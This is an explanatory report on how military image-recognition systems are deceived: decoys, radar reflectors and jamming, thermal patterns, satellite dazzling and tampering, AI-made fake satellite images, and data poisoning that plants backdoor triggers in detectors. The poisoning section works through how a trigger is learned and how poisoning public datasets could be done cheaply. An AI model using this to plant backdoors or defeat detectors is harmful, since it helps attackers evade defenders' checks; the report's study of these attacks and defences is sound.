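Decoys add false targets for the enemy to find, so they lower a detector's precision, whereas paint lowers its recall (both terms are defined in the first section). Suppose an army has 10 launchers and sets out 30 good dummies, and the detector finds 90 per cent of both. It draws 36 boxes, of which 9 contain real launchers, so precision is 25 per cent. If analysts examine all 36 boxes and reject two thirds of the dummies, 18 boxes remain and half of them are still wrong.

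The best-documented decoys of this war are drones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, which Russia launches alongside armed Shahed drones. Each carries a device that makes its radar echo resemble a Shahed's. A person watching the radar screen therefore sees the same false echo that the software receives, whereas a person can still recognise a striped truck as a truck. Maurin cites media reports that decoys make up 50 per cent of the swarms.

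The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the attacker did. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, and with its own long-range decoy. A defender could use up to four Stings against a $10,000 decoy without spending more than the attacker.

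There is much less evidence that decoys fool automated classifiers. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post and later founded a company that makes decoys, calls this a proposal, not an observed result. He did observe deception working on people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from the command post, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench. Maurin expects a new decoy to fool software briefly, until the developers train the classifier on confirmed examples.

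Cheap decoys can also be too crude to fool some sensors. Russia has painted outlines of submarines on quays at its naval bases, and Militarnyi's *Russians draw outlines of submarines in the port of Novorossiysk* describes them as ineffective against high-resolution optical satellites and useless against radar ones. Army Recognition reported that British intelligence thought similar silhouettes were probably meant to mislead drone operators. A flat outline has a better chance of fooling operators, because they may see only a few seconds of poor video and not notice that the submarine has no height.

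## Deceiving radar and infrared recognition

Ordinary paint that confuses a camera does not affect an imaging radar. The radar's waves are a few centimetres long and a coat of paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick, so the pulse passes through the paint and reflects off the metal underneath. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image records how much energy each spot on the ground sends back, which depends on shape, angle and material. A flat steel panel tilted away from the sensor looks dark because it reflects the pulse elsewhere, while a right-angled corner looks bright because it reflects the pulse back to the sensor.

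To deceive a radar, an attacker therefore has to change the echo. Zhang and colleagues at RAND looked briefly at three ways to weaken or mask it, and thought none generally practical. Parking behind a hill puts a vehicle in radar shadow, but only from some directions, and the radar's operator chooses the direction. Interference from power lines can obscure small objects, but only where there are power lines. Radar-absorbing paint works but costs too much for most ground vehicles. The remaining option is to add energy, either by reflecting the radar's own pulses or by transmitting new ones.

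### RAND's corner reflectors

A corner reflector is three metal plates joined at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar pulse bounces from plate to plate and returns to the radar. The standard measure of how strongly an object reflects radar is its radar cross-section. A reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide can have a cross-section of 500 square metres, which is enough to mask the reflection of whatever is next to it.

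Zhang and colleagues tested the idea entirely on a computer. They trained a detector on a version of MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten types of military vehicle, in which the vehicles are pasted into larger radar landscapes. They then calculated the bright spot a one-foot reflector would produce and added it to the images.

| Simulated reflectors | Detector's mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
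| On the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| At random places in the scene | 57% |
| On the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Reflectors scattered over the landscape made no difference, so the damage to recognition came from covering the vehicles. When the team searched for the best positions for three reflectors on a few images, those positions were clustered around a single vehicle.

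Some of the drop to 32 per cent may come from vehicles that the detector found but misclassified, because a box counted as correct only if it also had the right label out of the ten vehicle types. The detector recovered after retraining, but only in a test with the same reflector in the same central position, so it is unknown whether it would still work if the reflector were moved to the bonnet.

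RAND concluded that hiding things this way is a poor tactic because the defender can retrain the model, and because a cluster of unnaturally bright spots may prompt someone to send a camera. The second reason seems stronger, since simple software can detect bright spots without a neural network.

### Attacks on pixels and attacks on echoes

Most published attacks on radar recognition alter the finished image, and many of these changes could not be produced outdoors. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), for instance, warps a radar image until a classifier mislabels the vehicle in it, but nobody on the ground could warp a parked tank's echoes that way. Other attacks seem physically possible but get a detail wrong. *SAIPAS* points out that one well-known method puts bright reflections in a vehicle's radar shadow, where no pulse arrives to be reflected.

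Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tried to narrow the gap by computing a pattern that darkens a ship slightly instead of covering it with something conspicuous. They had full knowledge of the detector and tested the pattern on 100 images.

| | Unaltered | Best older patch | Darkening pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
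| mAP | 97.9% | 64.0% | 37.2% |
| Ships missed | 4% | 30% | 41% |
| False boxes per image | 0.04 | 0.67 | 1.02 |

The comparison is biased towards the new method because the researchers used the labelled ship positions to place their own pattern on the ships, but placed the older patches at random, where they could land on open water. The detector still found 59 per cent of the ships, so much of the fall in mAP must come from false or misplaced boxes.

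The pattern existed only as altered pixels. Zhang, Qin and Wang envisage producing it with a jammer, but a jammer adds a signal, which darkens a ship only if the added wave cancels the real echo. Two equally strong waves cancel when they are perfectly out of step, but if the timing slips by a sixth of a wavelength, their sum is as strong as the original echo, and any further slip makes the ship brighter. At the 5.5-centimetre wavelength of Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, a sixth is about 9 millimetres, and the jammer would have to stay within that margin while the satellite moves at more than 7 kilometres a second. The paper shows a weakness in the detector but is far from demonstrating a usable jammer.

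### Reflectors placed by computer

*SAIPAS*, from Adelaide University with US Air Force funding, is much closer to something a crew could build. It simulates how a pulse bounces inside each corner reflector, turns the echoes into an image using the same steps as a real radar, and adds the result to MSTAR pictures of the vehicle. A search procedure then adjusts where the reflectors stand and which way they face, keeping the changes that confuse the classifier most. Each reflector responds over about a quarter of a circle, so four of them facing different ways cover every direction.

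The fooling rate is the share of pictures the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

| Reflectors | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| One, viewing angle known exactly | 99.2% |
| One, viewing angle known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| Three, angle unknown | 40.7% |
| Four, angle unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight, angle unknown | 82.2% |
| Four, placed at random | 7.4% |

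The 99.2 per cent rate comes from testing each reflector on the same picture the software used to place it. The second row shows how far the rate can fall when the attacker knows the angle only roughly. Satellite orbits are public, but a commercial operator may have dozens of radar satellites, and the people on the ground do not know which one a customer has booked.

The last row partly supports the researchers' claim that their optimisation matters. But their random reflectors could land anywhere in the scene, and RAND had already found that reflectors away from the vehicle have no effect. A tougher control would put four reflectors on the vehicle without optimising their positions. RAND's crude central reflector lowered its detector's mAP by 25 points, so part of the gap between 7 and 69 per cent probably comes from simply having reflectors on the vehicle.

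Attacks computed on one classifier sometimes worked on another. Reflectors placed to fool AConvNet, a network designed for radar, fooled the general-purpose network AlexNet 76.9 per cent of the time, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. Attacks transferred less well between other pairs of networks, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool.

A wrong label also has to help the attacker. *SAIPAS* counts any mistake as a success, but eight of the ten vehicles in MSTAR are armoured, and the set includes two tanks, the T-62 and T-72, and two troop carriers, the BTR-60 and BTR-70. An analyst told that a T-72 is a T-62 will still send someone to look. The attack also does not try to stop a detector from finding the vehicle.

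The simulation leaves out reflections between the reflectors and the hull, and cases where the vehicle blocks a reflector from view. It assumes that the reflectors are in exact positions, some of which might obstruct a hatch or a gun, and the crew would have to remount and realign them whenever the vehicle moved. According to *SAIPAS*, no one has demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system outside simulation. RAND had found only digital attacks in 2022, and papers in the four years since have improved the modelling but have not produced a flight test.

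The two studies also disagree about how much a person would notice. *SAIPAS* argues that people find radar images so hard to read that an attack hardly needs to be subtle, while RAND thinks reflectors stand out. Both can be right, because an analyst who can't tell one tank from another can still spot four bright points in an empty field.

### Transmitting noise and false echoes

A transmitter on the ground has an advantage over a satellite's radar because its signal makes only one trip, while the radar's pulse spreads out and weakens on the way down and the echo weakens again on the way up. The transmitter can swamp the echoes with noise using fairly modest power. A strong enough signal saturates the receiver, which then clips everything above its limit and distorts the real echoes too. *Precise Representation Model of SAR Saturated Interference* (2025) mentions reported cases of saturation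 on a Chinese radar satellite and a Chinese aircraft.

Creating false echoes takes more skill. The transmitter records an incoming pulse and sends back a copy. The radar measures distance by timing the pulse's round trip, and light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so a copy sent one microsecond late looks like an object 150 metres further away. To form a sharp image of a false vehicle instead of a smear, the copies must also change from pulse to pulse as a real object's echoes would while the radar flies past. This is why Zhang and colleagues say the technique needs very accurate tracking of the sensor.

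The deception happens before the image is formed. The radar's processor builds the image from the mixed echoes, so the false vehicle appears in it like any other. An analyst has no original to compare it with, and a better-trained detector would only find the false vehicle more reliably. RAND therefore treats transmitters as a threat to radar itself rather than a weakness that AI introduces. That classification is fair, but a force that has automated its radar analysis has fewer people to question why a new battalion has appeared overnight.

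### Stripes over Sevastopol

Russia has reason to interfere with radar satellites. FPRI, an American think tank, reports in *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) that Russian analysts are highly alarmed by commercial synthetic aperture radar because it works through cloud and undermines traditional camouflage. The Space Review's *Russia gears up for electronic warfare in space (part 1)* describes mobile ground systems, including the truck-mounted Krasukha-4, built to disrupt radar reconnaissance satellites.

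The best-known images of apparent jamming come from Sentinel-1, whose images are free to the public. On 23 November 2023, interference degraded its images of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. The next evening, the interference covered the whole city and hid the ships in the harbour, according to Naval News' *Russia's Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible*. The outlet thought a powerful jammer caused it, but said the satellite might not have been the target.

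Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* attributes the interference to ordinary radar use, which is probably correct. Sentinel-1 shares its frequency band with many military radars on the ground. When one operates under the satellite's path, its pulses mix with the echoes and produce a stripe about 250 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide. The two European Space Agency managers responsible for the satellite said this was common in conflict areas and that they did not consider it deliberate. Armada suspects the 96L6, a search radar that serves Russia's S-400 air defence missiles, and knew of no Russian jammer that covered that band.

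An image-analysis firm told Naval News that radar satellites on another band, the X-band, seemed unaffected. This doesn't show whether the interference came from a jammer aimed at Sentinel-1 or from an air defence radar on Sentinel-1's band, because neither would affect X-band satellites.

Similar caution applies to a Russian claim of July 2026. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) printed a striped radar picture as evidence that electronic warfare units had blinded NATO spy satellites over southern Russia, the Moscow region, the Volga and western Siberia. It credits the picture to NASA's public Earthdata service, which suggests that a civilian satellite took it. All those regions also have air defence radars.

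Whatever its cause, an interference stripe hides everything under it from both software and people, and the European Space Agency's filters remove only some of the interference. *RFI Removal from SAR Imagery via Sparse Parametric Estimation of LFM Interferences* (2025) says this is partly because existing methods are designed for a single sweeping signal, while real interference often contains several. The stripe is obvious, though, so the user knows that part of the image is missing and can order another image from a satellite on a different band.

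The stripe also reveals the location of its source. In 2018, researchers noticed that Sentinel-1 images revealed American-made Patriot missile batteries (Euromaidan Press, *We tracked secret Russian missile launchers in Ukraine using public satellite data*, 2024). Bellingcat's *Radar Interference Tracker* now lets anyone look for such radars. In January 2026, two satellite systems, one of them a radar mission, located a GPS jammer near Shiraz in Iran to within a few kilometres (GPS World, *Converging on the Jammer*). A jammer that is not transmitting can still be spotted because it is large and has a distinctive aerial. The satellite firm ICEYE published a night-time radar image of a jammer in Kaliningrad with its antenna raised. Spider's Web's *Polski satelita pokazał, co zagłusza komunikację nad Bałtykiem* (2026) identifies it as a Krasukha-2.

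None of these public images shows a false vehicle, but this is only weak evidence that nobody plants false vehicles, because a convincing one would look real.

### Hot, cold and shiny

How bright a surface looks to a thermal camera depends mostly on its temperature, but also on its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how readily it gives off heat radiation. An opaque surface with low emissivity makes up the difference by reflecting its surroundings. Summed over all wavelengths, the radiation leaving it is:

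radiation = e × σ × T⁴ + (1 − e) × σ × S⁴

Here e is the emissivity, σ is a physical constant, T is the surface's temperature and S is the temperature of whatever it reflects, both in kelvin.

A truck bonnet at 47°C, under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −13°C, looks to an infrared camera like a surface at about 45°C if its emissivity is 0.95, which is typical of paint. With an emissivity of 0.50, the same bonnet looks like a surface at about 21°C. Real cameras record only a band of wavelengths, so their figures would differ. Ordinary paints have similar emissivities whatever their colour, which is why the black paint on the Sergei Kotov did not show in the night-time infrared footage.

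An attacker can make a pattern out of warm and cold areas or out of dull and shiny ones. Heat spreads, which blurs sharp edges, and the pattern drifts as the day warms up. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) therefore uses smooth, curved cold shapes instead of fine texture. The researchers computed a single design to hide many different pedestrians, whereas most earlier infrared attacks needed a new one for each person, pose or scene. They tested it digitally on five sets of infrared images and nine detectors, and then physically, with a success rate of 92.59 per cent.

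This result is much better than any from outdoor trials of overhead patches, but it concerns people rather than vehicles. A pedestrian is a small warm shape of fairly even temperature, which a few cold areas can break up. A design for a truck would have to deal with the heat from its engine, exhaust and tyres.

*AdvDyn* (2026) proposes panels that could switch patterns as the scene changes. They would use some new materials that alter their emissivity when a voltage is applied. Because these materials do not get hotter or colder, the design avoids the spreading of heat. However, it requires powered panels on the outside of a military vehicle, which would be hard to keep working in mud.

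### Can one object deceive every sensor?

Deceiving two sensors at once looks feasible. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch designed to fool detectors that use ordinary and infrared cameras together. Colours absorb different amounts of sunlight, so the patch's coloured pattern also becomes a faint temperature pattern. In outdoor tests, the detector's confidence score for the patched car stayed below 0.5 at various angles and distances and against several backgrounds. The effect presumably weakens at night, when the patch cools to an even temperature and thermal cameras are most useful.

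The patch measured about 1.2 metres square and covered roughly 30 per cent of the vehicle. RAND's main patches on the Jeep were the same size and hid nothing from a drone. Thermal cameras usually have coarser sensors, which makes the attack harder. By the formula in the first section, a thermal camera with 12-micrometre elements and a 12-millimetre lens records 10 centimetres per pixel from 100 metres up. The patch would fill 12 by 12 pixels, compared with 40 by 40 in the example drone's ordinary camera.

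Nobody seems to have published a test of one object that deceives visible, infrared and radar recognition together. Such an object is physically possible, since colour, heat and radar echo are largely separate properties and a builder could set each one. But the parts interfere with each other. Metal reflectors that confuse a radar classifier appear as odd shapes to a camera and, if left bare, as cold, shiny spots to a thermal camera. The computed pattern would have to allow for the reflectors from every angle.

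If sensors fail independently, a disguise's chances of fooling each one also multiply. Suppose a disguise hides a vehicle from a visible-light detector 90 per cent of the time, from an infrared detector 90 per cent and from a radar detector 69 per cent. It would then evade all three 56 per cent of the time, and a defender who acts on any single detection would find the vehicle the other 44 per cent.

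Faking a vehicle is easier than hiding one, because a false target has to fool only one sensor. Even if the defender wants to fool radar, infrared and visible-light sensors together, a full-size dummy with a metal skin, a heater and the right paint could do so without a computed adversarial pattern, and it would fool the human analyst as well. The Gerbera drone similarly passes for a Shahed on radar.

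## Blinding cameras and altering or faking satellite images

Patterns, reflectors and decoys change the scene or the signals coming from it. An adversary can also attack the image without changing the scene, by flooding the camera with light, altering the image before it reaches the user, or faking one.

### Dazzle and damage

Each element of a camera's sensor turns light into electric charge and can hold only a limited amount. Suppose a truck has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the road beside it has a brightness of 100. If stray light adds 50 to both, the truck still stands out, but if it adds 200, both reach 255 and no later processing can recover the difference. Surplus charge can also spill into neighbouring elements, and the optics scatter some of the light, so one bright point can wipe out a much larger part of the picture.

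CSIS's *Space Threat Assessment 2025* defines dazzlers as weapons meant to blind an optical sensor temporarily. The effect stops when the light stops. Stronger light can permanently damage the sensor's elements, leaving dead spots in every later image. The satellite's owner may not know whether the sensor is permanently damaged until the camera takes its next picture somewhere else.

A laser that dazzles a satellite's camera mostly protects the ground around the laser, because its light has to enter the telescope, which sees only a narrow strip. At 31 centimetres per pixel, a camera 40,000 pixels wide covers a strip about 12 kilometres across. Russia's deployment of its Peresvet laser alongside missile units is consistent with this limit. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026), Russia began supplying Peresvet to five strategic missile divisions in 2018, and the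 laser can hide missile deployments by blinding satellite sensors. The Space Force also says China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage sensors, and thinks China could have lasers able to damage a satellite's structure by the mid-to-late 2020s.

The Space Force has an interest in emphasising these threats, and it describes what the lasers can do without citing any case of their use. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) uses public sources to assess 13 countries with anti-satellite programmes of some kind. It found that armed forces had used only non-destructive methods in active conflicts, and that France and Germany were interested in non-destructive lasers. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals. CSIS (2025) saw no public sign that any country had tested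 or used a laser dazzler in roughly the year to April 2025. That is weak evidence of restraint, because dazzling a satellite leaves no debris and its owner has little reason to tell an opponent that the attack worked.

Light can also mislead a neural network without blanking the whole picture. Many small cameras read an image row by row, so a flickering light brightens some rows and leaves others unchanged. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) measured dazzle on a laptop's camera, then used the resulting lines as an adversarial pattern. Drones carry similar cameras, but keeping a light steadily on a moving drone's lens would be much harder than on a stationary laptop's, and a satellite telescope would be harder still to hit.

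### Tampering on board and on the ground

Unlike a saturated image, a competently altered one gives the user no sign that something is wrong. In April 2023 the European Space Agency (ESA) let a team of four from the French company Thales attack OPS-SAT, a small satellite that ESA used for experiments in orbit. The team gained access to parts of the onboard software that were normally closed to experimenters. It then replaced an image from the satellite's camera and turned the spacecraft away from its intended direction, according to ESA (2023).

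Thales (2023) also says in its press release that the team could mask chosen geographic areas in the images and conceal its activity from ESA. The two accounts are compatible, but only Thales, which sells security services, mentions the masking and concealment. ESA knew about the test in advance, supervised it and could take the satellite back at any time, so the press release's headline that Thales "seizes control" of the satellite needs qualifying.

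OPS-SAT was an unusually easy target. ESA says none of its other satellites lets outside teams run software on board, and the Thales team had inside information and a copy of the satellite to practise on. ESA has since closed the route the team used. The exercise therefore shows that whoever controls a satellite's computer can control its pictures, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to break into a military satellite. Neither account describes testing whether an analyst or a detector would have noticed the changes.

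An intruder may find the ground system easier to reach than the satellite. ESA's *SITH*, a project to authenticate satellite images, notes that an image typically passes through dozens of organisations with different security standards and travels over open networks where someone could inject altered material. The Secure World Foundation documents major breaches of ESA's own computer systems, though a breach does not mean that anyone altered an image. An intruder who reaches stored images can also corrupt the training data for future models (see the next section).

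### How software invents an overhead scene

Generative models make new images that resemble the ones they trained on. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to tell generated images from real ones and another to make images that the first mistakes for real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from real images. It can then turn pure noise into a new scene step by step, guided by a written description. Researchers also give such models a layout map to control what appears where, mostly to make extra training data, as *Generating Satellite Imagery Data for Wildfire Detection through Mask-Conditioned Generative AI* (2026) describes.

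A forger seldom needs to invent a whole scene. In inpainting, the user marks part of a real photograph and the model fills only that part, so the surrounding roads, fields and shadows are genuine. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, note that the model tends to stretch an object until it fills the marked area. An analyst can check for this by measuring the object. At 31 centimetres per pixel, a 15-metre fighter should be about 48 pixels long, so a much longer one is suspect.

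### Software that looks for fakes

The most informative test of software that detects fake images comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) collected 8,500 real overhead images from six sources and 7,500 synthetic ones from eight generators. They trained five classifiers to label images real or fake, then tested them on generators and image sources the classifiers had not seen.

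| Classifier | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The results fall from the second column to the third because of real images taken by unfamiliar cameras, 46 per cent of which Co-Spy labelled as fake. Every classifier caught the fakes at the same rate in both tests. An intelligence agency could have the same problem as soon as it started using images from a new satellite company.

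When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. On new generators and sources, DINOv3-sup correctly identified 72 per cent of fakes and 93 per cent of real images. If 100 in every 100,000 images were fake, it would catch 72 fakes, miss 28 and wrongly flag about 7,000 real images, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

High accuracy on older collections does not reliably predict accuracy on modern fakes. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) reported 95 per cent accuracy for a transformer and 87 per cent for an older kind of network, but both were trained and tested on the same two collections of GAN-made fakes. The older network sometimes mistook real deserts and cloudy seas for fakes. Classifiers that Arndt and colleagues trained on one of those collections scored 98 to 100 per cent on it but only 45 to 64 per cent on the Oak Ridge images, where guessing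 would score 50.

Finding the altered part of an image is also difficult. Arndt and colleagues scored a program called TruFor on how well the pixels it marked matched the pixels someone had changed, with 1 as a perfect score. After training on an older set of forgeries, it scored 0.95 on that set and 0.27 on their own images. Training on their images raised the 0.27 to 0.80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture remained among the hardest changes to find, probably because they have the same grain, light and sharpness as their surroundings.

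People without training also do badly. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, analysed an online game in which more than 12,500 players correctly told real pictures from artificial ones only 62 per cent of the time. They struggled most with landscapes. The game did not use satellite images, which would have been even less familiar to most players.

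### Fakes from recent conflicts

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an image viewed more than a million times appeared to show two craters at India's Adampur air base. Pro-Pakistan accounts said it proved that a strike had destroyed an S-400 air defence battery. The analyst Damien Symon replied that someone had added the craters, since none are visible in an image that Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite took on 11 May, after the ceasefire. Sentinel-2 has a resolution of 10 metres per pixel at best, so this comparison can rule out large craters but not small ones. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster with a partisan tone, reports that Symon later debunked other images of supposed damage to Indian bases.

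During the war with Iran in 2026, the state-linked Tehran Times posted "before and after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post drew over 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) established that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain. The first picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles, and in the second the buildings had changed shape. Genuine satellite images showed that Iran had damaged the Bahrain base, so exposing a fake picture of an attack does not prove that no attack happened.

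Altered images can also be attributed to the wrong source. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company, posted a colour image on X of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. The American company Vantor recognised it as its own black-and-white image, which someone had coloured with AI. But according to DW, MizarVision had already said that any account using its name on X was an impostor, so someone else may have posted the image.

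Making such images briefly became very easy on 30 July 2026, when Google Earth gained a button that altered its satellite pictures to match a typed request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo, made with the tool, beside a real one. Reporters for NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) used it to make an image of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. Google withdrew the tool the next day. The company had pointed out that every image carried a hidden watermark identifying it as AI-made, but a watermark helps only if someone checks for it, and a forger can choose a generator that adds none.

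### The public and the military supply

All of these fakes misled, or could have misled, people on social media. No enemy is publicly known to have inserted a fabricated image into the imagery that a military's analysts and detectors use. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that altered public maps would not fool another country's military intelligence. This is reasonable for a state with its own satellites, but smaller armed forces that depend on commercial images have less to compare those images with.

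The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would probably keep such an incident secret. The US imagery agency NGA took the danger seriously enough to have an engineering team certify its images and their metadata, according to its chief information officer in Breaking Defense's *NGA working with NRO to target satellite imagery ‘deep fakes’*.

The Federation of American Scientists says a Dutch company sold it a doctored satellite image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands. It describes the alteration as censorship of a military site rather than an enemy operation, but a buyer who trusted the seller would still have been deceived. Fake images shared publicly could also enter military analysis indirectly, if analysts use social media posts to confirm what they think they see in a satellite image.

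Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real images. A government whose forces have bombed a school can call a satellite image of the damage a forgery, or publish a fake one that shows the school intact.

### Checking where an image came from

A cryptographic signature lets a user confirm that a file has not changed since someone signed it. Software reduces the file to a short code called a hash, which is completely different if even one pixel changes. In the usual scheme, the sender signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Signing inside the camera gives the best protection, because an intruder at any later stage cannot alter the image without invalidating the signature.

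However, ordinary processing also breaks it. Users rarely receive the raw data, since suppliers sharpen images, correct their geometry and compress them. SITH is therefore meant to sign the data at each step of delivery, using a hash-based scheme that does not need key pairs, so that the user can trace an image back to its origin. It was still at the design stage in March 2025. Grzybowski proposes a similar approach with an independent public log of every processing step.

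A valid signature does not rule out deception before an image was signed. If a satellite's main computer signs the images, an intruder who controls that computer, as the Thales team did on OPS-SAT, could alter an image before it is signed. A supplier can also sign an image it has doctored. Nor does a signature reveal whether an object in the image is a decoy.

Users can check a satellite image against one from a second provider without having to trust the first. After militants attacked the airport at Niamey, in Niger, on 29 January 2026, news reports carried an image that appeared to show smoke and fires there. Vantor compared it with a photograph its own satellite had taken of the airport that day and found that the smoke was AI-generated and the image showed a different airport, according to SpaceNews. Such comparisons work well for buildings and runways but much less well for a truck,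 which can drive away in the hours between two satellites' passes. A decoy can also pass this check, because two honest providers will both photograph it.

The second image may also be unavailable. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the American company Planet Labs was withholding all its images of the Middle East from the public at the US government's request.

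Orbits and shadows provide a check that needs no second image. Satellite orbits are public, and a satellite at 500 kilometres passes over about 7 kilometres of ground every second. If a forger gives a time that is wrong by ten minutes, the satellite was about 4,200 kilometres away. The date, time and place also fix the sun's height in the sky, and on flat ground:

shadow length = height of the object ÷ tan(sun's angle above the horizon)

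A 20-metre tower casts a shadow of 17 metres when the sun is 50 degrees above the horizon and 29 metres when it is at 35 degrees. At 31 centimetres per pixel, these shadows are 54 and 92 pixels long. A shadow of the wrong length or direction therefore reveals an inserted building, unless cloud has removed all shadows from the image.

A forger who alters a genuine image avoids most of these mistakes, because the satellite really was overhead and the shadows are real. If the forger erases a parked truck and its shadow, the analyst has nothing to measure. Only the signed original, or another image taken at nearly the same time, would show that the truck had been there.

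## Poisoned training data, hidden triggers and stolen models

An adversary can also attack a detector before anyone uses it, by tampering with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. This is called data poisoning, and it can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An adversary who steals the finished model can use it to prepare patches and other attacks against every system that runs it.

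### From public images to field updates

Few developers train a detector from scratch. Most take a network that someone else has pretrained on public images and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own images.

Collecting public images is the easiest stage for an outsider to reach. Many large image sets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. Some of those domains expire, so an attacker can buy one and put different pictures there, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the public set's 400 million captioned pictures, would cost roughly $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

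Commercial satellite images are harder to poison, because the attacker has to break into the systems of the supplier or of an organisation that passes the images on. A labelling contractor's staff don't need to break in. If a thousand people labelled equal shares of 1.4 million images, each would control 1,400 labels. Labellers usually cannot alter the images, but they can use something already in them as the trigger. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the trigger is a red car, and the attacker mislabels some of the images that contain one.

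Anyone can publish a pretrained model, so an attacker can release a tampered copy under almost the same name as the trusted original. Developers often fine-tune models on rented computers, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could change the data, the training code or the weights. After delivery, developers may retrain the model on images from the field, including scenes the enemy arranged.

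### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a model labels pictures of vehicles as "launcher" or "bus". Its training set has 10,000 pictures, half of each kind. An attacker picks 100 launcher pictures, 1 per cent of the set, adds an orange square to each vehicle's roof and changes the labels to "bus".

Suppose the model adds 2 to its score when it finds a launcher's shape and adds w when it finds an orange square. The logistic function from the first section turns the score into a confidence that the vehicle is a launcher. Because w starts at 0, every launcher gets a confidence of 0.88, with or without a square. This contradicts the label on the 100 altered pictures. The usual training penalty, the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the label, is about 2.1 for each of them.

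If w falls to −5, the launcher confidence for those pictures drops to 0.05, and so does the penalty. The penalty on the other 9,900 pictures stays the same because none of them has an orange square. Training therefore pushes w down.

A buyer who tests the model on 1,000 ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong, but when a crew paints an orange square on a real launcher, the model classifies it as a bus with 95 per cent confidence.

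This technique goes back to BadNets, which achieved very high attack success rates while preserving accuracy on ordinary images, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). Researchers measure such attacks with two test sets. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, uses one clean set and one with a small white square stamped on each picture. A buyer can run only the clean test, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

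An attacker backdoors a detector by changing the boxes in the training data as well as the labels. *BadDet+* (2026) lists the main variants, in which the trigger makes the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mislabel one object or every object in the picture.

At long range, a backdoor has a big advantage over an adversarial patch because the attacker chooses the trigger and can make it coarse. A patch has to exploit weaknesses the model already has, often with detail too fine for a satellite to resolve. At 31 centimetres per pixel, a plain square 2 metres wide covers six or seven pixels in each direction, which may well be enough for a trigger.

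The trigger still has to work outdoors. *BadDet+* cites earlier research in which triggers stamped digitally onto training pictures worked poorly on real objects such as traffic signs. Adding pictures of physical triggers to the training data helped. The trigger need not look like a pattern, and other researchers have used a particular T-shirt or a basketball.

### Backdoors in satellite image models

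*Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks* (Brewer, Lin and Runfola, 2022) was the first study of backdoors in satellite image models. The models classified land use and road quality. The trigger was a white square 25 pixels wide, which would be 7.5 metres across on the ground in the land-use images, at 30 centimetres per pixel. The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending heavily on the classes targeted and on features common in satellite images. Two existing defences were generally ineffective.

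*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) describes a trigger designed to go unnoticed by people. The method splits each picture into a coarse layer of broad light and dark areas and a layer of fine detail. It then mixes 60 per cent of the picture's coarse layer with 40 per cent of another image's and puts the original detail back, which leaves the picture looking almost unaltered.

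They poisoned 30 per cent of the training pictures in two public datasets and tried the white square for comparison. These are their results for ResNet18, a common classifier.

| Trigger | Small set: accuracy on clean pictures | Small set: attack success | Large set: accuracy on clean pictures | Large set: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| White square | 83.7% | 45.0% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
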